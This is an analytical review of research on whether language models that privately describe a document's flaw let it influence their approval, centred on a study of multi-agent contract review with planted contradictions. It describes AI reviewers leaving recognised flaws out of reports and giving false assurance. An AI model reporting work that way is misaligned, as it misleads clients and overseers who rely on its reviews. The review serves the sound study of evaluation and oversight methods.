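# Whether a language model that correctly describes a flaw weighs it when deciding to approve

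## What it means for a model to recognise a flaw and to weigh it

Firms now use language models to review contracts, technical specifications and code, and the model usually ends its review by approving the document or sending it back. A researcher can also ask the model questions while it works and keep the exchange out of the finished review. The model's reply to such a question is called a probe answer. Sometimes a probe answer accurately describes a serious flaw, but the model still approves the document. It is then unclear whether the flaw influenced the approval at all, or whether the model described it only because it was asked.

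Suppose a software licence and joint development agreement sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, but a clause much further on gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about termination. A model reviewing the agreement identifies both clauses and describes the conflict when asked privately, yet its review approves the agreement without mentioning the conflict. Fukui (2026) planted these clauses in a test document for *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*. The rest of the case is simplified, since the private notes Fukui quotes describe a contract that favours one party, not this conflict.

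A keyed defect is a flaw that a researcher plants in a document, recording in an answer key where it is and what is wrong. A clean control is the same document without the flaw. A model recognises the defect if its description matches the key. A general complaint about the document does not count, even if it is fair.

### Four claims about the same approval

It is easy to slide from a good probe answer to a conclusion about the decision. Four separate claims lie along that slide, each asking for more than the one before:

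1. Description: the model describes the flaw when asked.
2. Registration: the model had registered the flaw before anyone asked.
3. Influence: the flaw changed the model's decision.
4. Mechanism: the flaw changed the decision through a process that works across different flaws and responds to how severe they are.

Only the last of these is a concern-to-report mechanism, meaning an internal process by which registering a flaw makes the model more likely to report it and withhold approval.

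The probe answer shows only whether the model can describe the flaw. It doesn't show whether the model would have registered the flaw without being asked, because the question itself may have directed the model's processing to the two clauses. Measuring the flaw's influence on the decision requires a comparison. The weight of a flaw is the probability that the model approves the clean control minus the probability that it approves the same document with the flaw in it. If a model approves 90 of 100 clean copies and 60 of 100 flawed ones, the weight is about 0.3. If it approves 90 of each, the weight is about zero, however well the model describes the flaw.

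A model may give some weight to one flaw without having a mechanism for weighing flaws. Such a mechanism would give weight to different kinds of flaws, and more weight to the more serious ones. A model without one might refuse to approve a contract with conflicting jurisdiction clauses, which lawyers write about often, but approve one with a voided liability cap, which would cost the client far more.

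Counting how often description and decision disagree is a poor substitute for this comparison, because a model can have a low rate of disagreement just by readily committing to an action. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of oncology decisions, found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next clinical step but the final decision did not reflect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, which the paper attributes to its readiness to commit to some action, often the wrong one.

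Comparing flaws that a model recognised with flaws that it missed would mix up the effect of recognition with that of severity. A similar problem arises in *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a simulated stock-ordering task in which the four models detected 84–88% of the hidden episodes of stress. Stock ran out more often in the stressed weeks they had diagnosed correctly than in those they had not. The diagnosis need not have caused the shortages, because part of the difference reflects how bad those weeks were. It is safer to compare the same document with and without a single flaw.

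### What "mere recall" can mean

A sceptic will call the private description "mere recall", meaning that the model can describe the flaw correctly when asked but does not use that description when deciding. But people use the phrase for at least three different things.

A model can describe a flaw correctly by repeating stock criticism. Contracts often favour the party that drafted them, so a model trained on legal commentary can write that the indemnities look lopsided without having processed these particular indemnities, and the remark may even be true. One check is whether the remark would fit the clean control equally well. Fukui's scoring rule guards against this problem in the finished reports. The judge, a language model given the answer key, credits a report only if it shows awareness that the two named sections are inconsistent with each other. A report that discusses only one of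 them gets no credit. The same rule can be used to score probe answers.

In other cases, the model describes the flaw specifically and correctly, but it works the flaw out from the text after the question has directed attention to possible conflicts. Any competent reader of the contract could do the same. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, makes a related argument against claims that language models introspect, saying that their self-reports rest on public text that would equally support judgments about another system's states. The model's role may also matter. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what a model judges right as an outside observer with what it does as the agent in a matched scenario, and the two can differ. A private question may likewise lead a reviewing model to answer as an observer.

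The remaining possibility is that the model makes something up. When asked what worried it about the agreement, a model can supply a worry because the question presupposes one. If it invents the flaw, a comparison with the answer key will reveal that. But a model can also describe the real clash between Singapore and Tokyo and falsely add that it noticed the clash early and judged it minor. The answer key can't be used to check that claim, because it covers only the document, not the course of the review.

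Stock criticism therefore does not count as recognition. A description the model draws from the text in front of it does count, but it does not prove registration. A made-up account of how the model reached its decision is the most misleading of the three, because it reads like direct testimony about registration and influence.

### How a model gets from activations to text

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model produces text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model computes a probability for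 every possible next token from the last token's list in the final layer. The system picks a likely one, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

The word "approved" depends on the activations at the point where the model produces it, so the clash between two clauses can affect that word only if information about the clash reaches that point through the layers. A probe answer comes from the same procedure run on a different input, one that contains the question. The model may therefore compute the clash when it answers the question, but not compute it, or not carry it forward, when it decides whether to approve. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, asked a model about its surroundings in separate runs through the network, so they excluded its reports from their measure of how well its beliefs and actions agreed.

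A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. Despite the name, it is unrelated to a probe answer. The researcher records activations for many documents, labels each document as flawed or clean, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the activations h come from a flawed document. The classifier's only input is the activations, so the model doesn't have to write anything about the flaw.

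The two instruments can give very different results. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous medical case above a random benign one. The model's own text detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points, which overstates the precision of the result because the first figure measures ranking and the second is a detection rate. Even so, hazards were far easier to detect from the model's activations than from its answers.

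### Why influence on behaviour is part of the standard

Harding (2023) argues in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that having readable information about a flaw in its activations is not enough for a model to represent the flaw. She sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input.

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
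- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

Let Z stand for whether the contract contains the clash, and h for the activations. Harding measures the information h carries about Z as I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the clash. A probing classifier that succeeds on unseen examples is enough to show that the activations carry such information.

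Testing whether the model uses the information about the clash requires an experiment. In an ablation, the researcher removes that information from the activations, leaves all other information intact, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. For a reviewing model, worse output would mean approving flawed contracts more often. If the approval rate does not change, the information was present but the model did not use it. Removing only that information is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties at once, so an imprecise edit could also impair the model's processing of the sentence.

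Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because people want explanations of failure as well as success. Her example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if the model has a representation that can be mistaken. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point with people who wear prism goggles, who reach to the wrong side of an object although their internal states carry as much information about it as anyone else's. Information alone therefore gives no reason to call the state an error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion but keeps conditions close to Harding's information and use. The dispute changes little for the contract, since both accounts require the model to use the information.

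Herrmann and Levinstein ask the corresponding question about belief and propose four standards, each a matter of degree. Accuracy requires what a researcher decodes from the model to be mostly true in areas where the model should have true beliefs. Coherence requires consistency under negation, rephrasing and combination. For example, a model that represents the two clauses as incompatible should not also represent them as jointly enforceable. Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, from contracts to cloud specifications. Use requires that the model tend to rely on the representation when deciding what to output.

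None of these is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested classifiers that seemed to detect truth from a model's activations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. The classifiers had presumably relied on something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. A classifier for contract flaws could likewise rely on any quirk that planting a flaw leaves in the text, rather than on the flaw itself.

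To test for use, they imagine a model that recommends an umbrella over a newspaper to someone about to walk out into the rain. A researcher then pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was relying on the belief. They concede that the test is harder in general, because a model's output depends on its aims as well as its beliefs, and true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one.

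These standards support requiring influence more firmly than they support requiring a general mechanism. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, included partly because a scattered representation would be of little use to the people measuring it. A model could track conflicts over jurisdiction with one process and conflicts over liability with another. It would then weigh some flaws without having a single concern-to-report mechanism.

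### A belief that is real and idle

A good objection to all this is that a belief can be real without affecting what someone does on a particular occasion. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described the belief that ice is thin as a bundle of tendencies: to say so, to skate warily, and to warn other skaters. Someone who gives no warning because he has not seen the other skaters still believes that the ice is thin. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) gives the example of Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest. He still believes the beer is there. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. A reviewing model may have some too, such as an instruction to check only formatting or a note that outside counsel has already dealt with jurisdiction.

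Schwitzgebel (2010), *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a driver named Ben who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he needs another route, but he drives to the bridge the next day and again the day after. Schwitzgebel regards this as an in-between case, in which it is wrong either to say flatly that Ben believes the bridge is closed or to deny it. Other philosophers he discusses, including Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, tie belief to a person's considered responses and treat habit as something else. On their view, the probe answer might count as the belief and the approval as a lapse. Even if we use "belief" their way, a client who relies on the approval still needs to know whether the model weighed the flaw, that is, whether the flaw affected the approval.

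The objection does rule out judging from one contract whether a model weighs a flaw. Okcu and colleagues show three cases in which a model moving through a simple grid correctly reports that a direction is blocked and then chooses it. They present the cases as illustrations, and the cases establish only that this happens. On Harding's account of information, a researcher can learn nothing about a property from a single activation, because information exists only in how activations vary across many inputs. Testing whether a model weighs a flaw likewise requires many decisions, with the flaw present in some and absent in others, and with possible reasons for approving despite the flaw removed or held constant.

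Smolin and Wilder (2026) give an example of such a design in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In each of three settings (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments), they took 500 cases and gave the model 16 different prompts on each. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single hidden degree of belief for each case from the replies, rather than treating any one reply as the model's belief, and required the chance of a given decision to rise or fall steadily with it. If one number per case could not account for the replies, there would have been no good reason to describe the model as having beliefs.

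For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from one group of replies ranked the held-out replies correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and the probabilities these models stated were fairly good measures of the hidden belief. That is a reason to treat a strong model's probe answer as evidence of how it decides. But each of these decisions depended on one unknown that the prompt had already singled out, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, whereas a model reviewing a whole contract isn't pointed to the Tokyo clause.

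## The study in which models described a flaw privately and approved the work

The Singapore and Tokyo clauses come from a May 2026 preprint by Hiroki Fukui, who works in neuropsychiatry at Kyoto University. He mainly wanted to know whether several copies of a model, each reading part of a document, still find the contradictions that one copy finds when it reads the whole. He turned to the private descriptions later, when he read through runs in which the group had reported nothing.

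### How Fukui set up the reviews

Fukui tested an arrangement he calls invisible orchestration. A hidden coordinator divides a job among several copies of a model, called workers. Their work ends up in a single report, which is all the user sees.

He planted four contradictions in each of four documents, which makes sixteen keyed defects. Each contradiction lies between two distant sections, so nobody can find it by reading either section alone. The licence agreement contains three besides the clash over courts:

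- It caps indemnities at 200%, but another clause exempts data breaches from any cap.
- It requires full disclosure of claims, but also imposes a five-year duty of non-disclosure with a 300% penalty.
- It lets each party commercialise jointly owned intellectual property independently, but a confidentiality clause demands written consent for joint work.

A single reviewer read the whole document in one condition, and five reviewers divided the sections between them in the other. Fukui kept the documents, scoring and random seed fixed and changed only the model. Five of the ten configurations he tested were Anthropic's Claude models, counting Opus 4.7 twice because he ran it with and without extended reasoning (the model writes out its working before it answers). He put a private question to each agent at turns 9 and 16, and the replies are called probe answers.

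For each configuration, the groups reviewed flawed documents 40 times, which gave them 160 chances to report a contradiction. They reviewed clean controls 24 times, which gave 96 chances of a false alarm. A judge model with the answer key checked whether each report named each contradiction. Fukui cut the reports off at 8,000 characters, so a contradiction named only after that point would count as missed.

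### What the groups missed

| Configuration | Found by one reviewer | Found by five | False alarms by five (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 77.5% | 13.8% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 0 |
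| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 0 |

Llama 3.3 found hardly any of the contradictions even when it read the whole document. For each of the other nine configurations, the detection rate fell by at least 66% when five reviewers divided the work, a drop Fukui calls a cliff. Extended reasoning roughly doubled the number of contradictions the Opus 4.7 groups found, but they still missed nearly three quarters of them.

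His explanation is that when the document is divided, no reviewer sees both halves of a contradiction. This is plausible, but the original runs did not divide the sections as he had preregistered, so he ran a corrected version on two of the four documents, using Opus 4.7 without reasoning. Detection fell from 87.5% with one reviewer to 15.0% with five, a relative drop of 83%, compared with 82% in the original runs. The corrected result supports his explanation for that model, but he did not repeat the test for the other nine configurations.

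Fukui credits his earlier paper, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), with discovering the cliff, but that paper doesn't show one for the model it mainly tested. Groups of five Sonnet 4.5 agents reviewed a specification containing a logical contradiction, a security hole and an ethical problem. They detected at least one error in all 125 runs, under every form of organisation, and the study had no single reviewer for comparison. The only collapse was in a pilot with Llama 3.3, whose detection rate fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds totalling 26 runs.

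Even the perfect score in *Invisible Orchestrators* should be read with caution, because Fukui scored it by keywords. All 60 runs on clean specifications also produced at least one keyword hit, so by that measure the agents raised a false alarm every time. The number of hits was more informative, since words linked to the logical contradiction appeared an average of 7.1 times in flawed runs and 1.2 times in clean ones. The agents were therefore probably responding to the planted errors, and a hidden coordinator doesn't by itself stop a group from finding flaws. The May study improved on this method by checking each report against a specific contradiction.

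No other research group appears to have repeated the May study. It included no model newer than Opus 4.7, so Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 are untested.

### Telling poor detection from reluctance to report

A reviewer can have a low detection rate because it can't tell flawed documents from clean ones, or because it can but requires a lot of evidence before it reports a flaw. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using false alarms as well as hits.

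The theory assumes that every document gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw. These amounts form one bell curve for clean documents and another, centred on a higher amount, for flawed ones. The reviewer reports a flaw whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards not reporting a flaw.

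Let H be the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

With reasoning on, Opus 4.7 scored 42 hits in 160 chances and 9 false alarms in 96. Fukui applies a common correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, because z is infinite when a count is zero. This gives H = 42.5/161 = 0.264 and F = 9.5/97 = 0.098. The z values are −0.63 and −1.29, so d' is 0.66 and c is 0.96. Under the model's assumptions, a d' of 0.66 means that a random flawed document gives more evidence of a flaw than a random clean one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

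Fukui describes six configurations as discriminating above chance because their d' is greater than zero. He does not allow for sampling error in that classification. The usual approximation for the variance of d' is H(1−H)/[160 φ(z(H))²] + F(1−F)/[96 φ(z(F))²], where φ is the height of the bell curve. Applied to his counts, it gives these 95% intervals:

| Configuration | d' | Approximate 95% interval | c |
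|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | −0.11 to 1.30 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.12 | −0.42 to 0.65 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.42 | −0.04 to 0.87 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 0.66 | 0.26 to 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | −0.51 to 1.60 | 2.29 |

Five of the six intervals include zero, so only Opus 4.7 with reasoning is clearly above chance. The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula treats all 160 opportunities as independent, even though each report supplies four of them and there are only four documents. The approximation is also rough where the counts are very small, as they are for Gemini.

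Counting whole runs avoids some of this. Opus 4.7 with reasoning reported at least one planted contradiction in 24 of 40 flawed runs (60%) and raised at least one false alarm in 6 of 24 clean runs (25%). This again suggests that it can tell flawed runs from clean ones. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 5 of 40 and 3 of 24, both 12.5%.

Dividing the document probably made the groups less sensitive than a single reviewer, so the cliff is unlikely to be only a change in the threshold for reporting. Fukui's main table has no false alarm rate for single reviewers, so we can't compare sensitivity directly. But if a single Opus 4.7 reviewer with reasoning had the group's d' of 0.66, its 76.9% hit rate would imply false alarms on about 53% of the chances in clean documents. A reviewer with that many false alarms would be of little use, so the single reviewer's d' was probably higher.

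Fukui also argues from c that as Anthropic strengthened its models' alignment, the training that makes them safe and helpful, they came to report flaws more readily, so they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. He calls this effect iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), he had already argued that alignment itself systematically produces disordered behaviour in groups of models.

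The rise in false alarms has some support. The number of runs with at least one false alarm rose from 1 of 24 to 6 of 24 across the five Claude configurations. A test for trend gives p = 0.011, although comparing only the first and last configurations gives p = 0.097. But c rises from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so it does not fall steadily as Fukui says. The last step in his series is the same model with reasoning switched on, not a new generation. Nobody measured how strongly each model was aligned, so general capability could also explain the pattern. Fukui accepts that he hasn't isolated the training step responsible.

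Reading c as a trait of the model is also a problem when a group produced the report, because c is calculated from the whole group's output. If the workers notice contradictions but their observations never reach whoever writes the report, hits and false alarms both fall and c rises, even though no reviewer has demanded more evidence.

### The contract run

This report's question arose from Opus 4.7's ninth review of the licence agreement with reasoning on. The model's final report flagged none of the four contradictions.

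The probe answers were more critical. One worker wrote that the agreement was "not balanced" and that all its asymmetries favoured the same side. Another wrote that the contract looked mutual but was actually one-sided. The worker added that you could see this only by comparing several sections and noticing that terms including the cap, the warranty and ownership all went against the same party. Fukui considers this essentially the finding that the planted defects were meant to draw out.

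In the closing exchanges, the workers admired how well the contract was crafted. One called it "a beautiful artifact, in a grim way". They said their own product was sound and praised the collaboration. They also kept bringing up a colleague called Emma and whether the group had smoothed over her absence too easily.

Fukui contrasts this with a run by Grok-4 on the same agreement. Working alone, Grok-4 had reported two of the contradictions, one over indemnities and one over courts. In the group it reported neither, and the group never discussed the contradictions. The closing turns dealt with the group's own politics, including whether Emma would speak.

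Fukui describes the Opus 4.7 run with a term from neurology, anosodiaphoria, a condition in which a patient knows that a limb is paralysed but is indifferent to it. It differs from anosognosia, in which the patient does not know about the paralysis. By analogy, he argues, the model saw the defect and recorded it accurately, then did not treat it as something it had to report. He uses the term to describe behaviour, not as a diagnosis, and says explicitly that it names no internal mechanism.

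He also argues that the behaviour is not sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, because he finds nobody in the transcript who would want the finding left out. A sycophantic model would withhold a finding to avoid friction, but he says this model kept it in its private notes and did not treat it as a problem. It focused instead, he says, on the product's quality and on fairness towards Emma.

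The argument is weaker than it looks because the workers were writing to each other, and their closing turns are full of mutual appreciation. A worker that leaves a complaint out of a friendly conclusion may well be avoiding friction with colleagues. The transcript is consistent with either indifference or this kind of agreeableness.

### Had the model seen the contradictions?

"Seen but not minded" applies only if the model saw the planted defect. The passages Fukui quotes describe a contract that favours one party, whereas the answer key lists pairs of clauses that cannot both apply. A contract can have either flaw without the other, so the passages don't show that the model saw the planted defect.

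The worker who mentions the cap, which is part of the indemnity conflict, complains that it harms one side, not that another clause removes it. The remark about ownership is related to the conflict over joint intellectual property but doesn't state it. Neither worker mentions the other two contradictions, between the duty to disclose claims and the duty to keep quiet, and between the courts in Singapore and Tokyo. Under the rule that Fukui's judge applied to the reports, these probe answers would score zero on all four contradictions.

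The passages Fukui quotes would probably also fit the clean control, because removing the Tokyo clause would leave the warranty and ownership terms as lopsided as before. The workers may have described the contract correctly and in detail, but they did not describe a keyed defect, so the passages do not count as recognition. Other probe answers from the same run, all of which Fukui has released, might be better evidence of recognition, but the published argument rests on the ones he quotes.

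His two main claims are also hard to combine. He explains the cliff by saying that the contradictions lay outside every worker's view, but he also says that in the same groups perception was intact and only concern was missing. No worker could have recognised a contradiction without access to both clauses, and if some worker did have access to both, the division of the document doesn't explain why the report omitted the contradiction. The claims could be reconciled if the workers picked up the general slant of the contract from their separate sections and from each other, but never identified the contradictions. That would fit the quoted answers well.

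The design may also have encouraged some of the apparently misplaced concern. In *Invisible Orchestrators*, the private question asked agents to write out whatever they had "thought, felt, or noticed", without worrying about whether it was correct. If Fukui kept similar wording in May, the aesthetic impressions and feelings in the answers are not surprising. Such an open question has the advantage of not pointing the model to a contradiction, but it also doesn't ask for a list of defects.

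The workers' interest in Emma also has a likely explanation. In the earlier study, Emma was the hidden coordinator, and the workers could not see her statements directly. If the May runs used the same cast, the workers had a colleague on the list who never seemed to speak. Their interest in her would then be a reasonable response to an odd situation created by the experiment, and weak evidence of what a model is concerned with when it overlooks a flaw.

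It is also unclear what the group approved. By Fukui's account, in the closing the group approved its own product and how well it had worked together, which is not quite the same as telling a client that the contract is safe to sign. The study scored whether a report named each contradiction but did not record a separate decision to approve or reject the document.

### Who wrote the report, and what reached them

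Even if a better probe answer were found that stated that the Singapore and Tokyo clauses conflict, it would still matter who gave it and whether the report's author ever received it.

Fukui describes "the model" as seeing the defect and then not weighing it. But the run used several copies of Opus 4.7, each of which saw only its own input, and two of them wrote the quoted answers. If one copy describes a flaw and another writes a report without learning of it, neither has disregarded the flaw.

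In *Invisible Orchestrators*, Fukui did not show an agent's probe answers to the other agents. If the May study worked the same way, a worker that described a flaw in a probe answer would have had to repeat it in the discussion or in its submitted work for that description to reach the report. The flaw's absence from the report might then be an access failure, in which the recognition never reaches the step where the decision is made.

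Fukui's account leaves the review process unclear. His methods describe reviewers who work independently on their own sections and a coordinator that combines the results, but the transcripts show a conversation in which workers comment on each other's contributions and finish the task together. In an independent review, the coordinator would see only what each worker submitted. In a discussion, a worker could raise a flaw and the others could dismiss it, or the worker could decide by itself to drop it. These would be very different failures, but the report would look the same.

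The timing of the question also matters, because a worker questioned at turn 9 still has time to bring the flaw up, while one questioned at turn 16 may have little chance to do so and may be looking back on a job it considers finished. Fukui quotes the two answers without saying which turn they come from. The remarks about the contract are partly in the past tense, which is weak evidence for the later turn.

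A reader of the released runs could check whether the worker wrote a particular observation anywhere besides the probe answer, whether that message was part of the input used to write the report, and whether the report then left the observation out. If all three were true of a run, and the flaw matched the key, that run would be much better evidence for indifference than the one Fukui presents. A single run still could not show how much the flaw had changed the chance of approval.

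### Why Fukui could not count the unconcerned reports

Fukui wanted to know how often a report gives false assurance, meaning that it affirms some aspect of a document as sound although the group has missed a defect there. He tried to measure this with a judge model, using three versions of its instructions, and compared its verdicts with his own hand coding of a set of reports. Precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the hand coding confirmed, ranged from about 17% to 50%.

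Even a fairly good judge can have low precision when false assurance is rare. Suppose 10 reports in 100 contain it, and the judge flags 8 of those but also 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 flags are correct, a precision of 31%. Counting the flags wouldn't give a trustworthy rate of false assurance either, since the count would give 26% when the true rate is 10%. Fukui's results also varied with the wording of the instructions, which makes any correction to the rate hard to defend.

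He then tried searching the reports for reassuring phrases, which failed for more ordinary reasons. "Resolved" appeared in sentences that reported a defect, and "approved" often referred to an editorial change. One model produced dozens of all-clear phrases in a single run, most of them about matters that were in order, such as the choice of an arbitration seat.

Fukui argues that a judge can check a contradiction in the document itself, while unconcern is not in any one text. Whether "the dispute provisions are sound" is a false assurance depends on the sentence, the defect the group missed, and what a competent reviewer would have said. A judge that reads only the report lacks most of that information. This explains why the scoring of defects was much more stable than the scoring of unconcern. Unconcern could still be measurable, and Fukui agrees that a method that considered how all three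 relate might succeed.

He is less convincing on human raters. He declines to use agreement between them as the standard because people trained in the same norms may share a blind spot. But the precision figures depend on reports he coded by hand. If human coding can't serve as a standard, the figures show only that the judge disagreed with the coder, not that it was wrong.

As a result, the study doesn't show how often models described a flaw privately and still approved the work. Opus 4.7 with reasoning missed all four contradictions in 16 of its 40 runs on flawed documents. Fukui discusses one of the 16 in detail as an unconcerned run, but nobody knows how many of the other 15 resemble it. Comparing a model's approval rates for flawed documents and clean controls would avoid having to judge a report's tone.

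## Checking that the model recognised this flaw

Fukui released the probe answers, the answer keys and the instructions for his judge model, so anyone could have the judge score the probe answers by the rule it applied to the reports, without running a new experiment. If an answer fails, the model didn't recognise the flaw, so there is no need to explain how recognising it affected the approval.

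### Scoring the private answer

A model might give either of these answers about the licence agreement:

- "Every dispute goes to arbitration in Singapore, but the Tokyo District Court has exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Both clauses can't apply."
- "The dispute terms favour the licensor, and enforcing them abroad could be slow and expensive."

The answer about Tokyo passes, but the complaint about the licensor fails because it would apply equally to an agreement without the Tokyo clause.

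The judge can also make mistakes. Suppose a worker writes that a colleague thinks the court clauses conflict, but that the clauses actually cover different disputes. The judge might give this answer credit for mentioning the contradiction, but it should get none because the worker denies that the contradiction exists. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a judge attributed errors to agents that had only reported them.

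A second judge helps catch labelling mistakes. In *Believed but Not Said*, a study of misinformation in group discussions, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a model from a different family relabel 200 private answers. The two judges agreed on 87.5% of answers, and adjusting for the disagreements lowered one of the main results from 60.5% to 57.8%.

### Clean and partial copies

The researcher should also ask the same questions about clean controls. Suppose model A reports a conflict over courts in 80 of 100 flawed agreements and 70 of 100 clean ones, while model B reports it in 60 flawed agreements and 5 clean ones. Model A finds more of the real conflicts, but most of its answers don't depend on the Tokyo clause. Its sensitivity, d', is 0.32, compared with 1.90 for model B.

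Fukui's clean controls lack all four contradictions, so they can't show which one caused a difference in the answers. A better control would replace the Tokyo clause with one of similar length that sends termination disputes to Singapore as well, and would keep the other three contradictions. The two copies would then match in length and style, with no gap where a clause was removed.

To measure how often a model could match the key by guessing, which clean controls don't show, the researcher can question another copy of the model that has read only part of the flawed agreement. This copy might see the 200% cap on indemnities but not the clause that exempts data breaches from it. Commercial contracts often include that exemption, so the copy could guess the contradiction. The Tokyo clause would be much harder to guess. If this copy matches the key in 30 of 100 attempts and one that read the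 whole agreement matches it in 35, reading both clauses added little to the second copy's score.

Fukui's corrected rerun may already contain this comparison. He gave the two halves of each contradiction to different workers, and he says he questioned every worker in every run. But the workers seem to have communicated with each other, and he notes that one worker's sections of the clinical specification could still contain both halves of some contradictions. Only answers from workers who had not yet heard from the others would give a usable baseline.

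### How a question can produce the recognition

A direct question such as "Do any clauses in this contract conflict?" can itself prompt the comparison it asks about.

In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a question can make. About 100 students contributed science questions containing natural errors, such as a false premise or missing information. The researchers tested four models on 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged impossible to answer as written.

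They presented each question in three ways. In the plain request, they asked only for an answer. In the request with a hint, they added that the model should say so if a problem with the question prevented an answer. In the direct question, they asked whether there was such a problem, yes or no, and why. The table shows how often each model recognised the fault.

| Model | Plain request | Request with a hint | Direct question |
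|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |

One question describes a classifier tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. It lists the classifier's accuracy as 95%, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct as 90%, and the share of positive cases it finds as 85%. When the researchers simply asked for a summary score based on these figures, GPT-4 calculated it. When they asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 replied that the figures couldn't all be true. It was right, because the second and third figures imply an accuracy of about 88%.

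The hint explicitly permitted the models to object, but they still recognised fewer than half of the faults. If they had already noticed the faults and kept quiet only because objections seemed unwelcome, the hint should have closed most of the gap. The direct question probably did more than reveal what the models had already noticed, because it also gave them the task of looking for a fault.

Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model called a question faulty when asked directly but answered it anyway when simply asked for an answer. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense, and in about 12%, it gave a plausible answer that the researchers attribute to a preference for being helpful. They say the model "knows" the question is faulty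 in that last group, but their evidence is its answer to the direct question, and asking that question may have led the model to recognise the flaw.

The figures for direct questions are also hard to interpret because all 1,000 questions were faulty, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The figures for plain requests may be too low, since the scoring gave no credit to a response that pointed out the fault and then answered anyway. All four models are now old, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

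A model's "yes" can also be correct for the wrong reason. One question presupposes that geologists look for oil in folded rock layers called synclines, when the folds that typically trap oil are anticlines. GPT-4 flagged this question, but for its grammar rather than the geological mistake. Scoring the answer against a key would have revealed that GPT-4 had missed the mistake.

Ahn and colleagues then trained Qwen on its own earlier responses, teaching it to begin by choosing whether to diagnose a question or answer it. Under the plain request, its success rate rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. This suggests that Qwen had much of the ability it needed but rarely used it unless asked. However, some of the rise could come from Qwen objecting more readily. A version trained on GPT's responses wrote a diagnosis for about 13% of the questions in a test of causal judgment, even though none of those questions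 were faulty. It wrote none in a harder science test.

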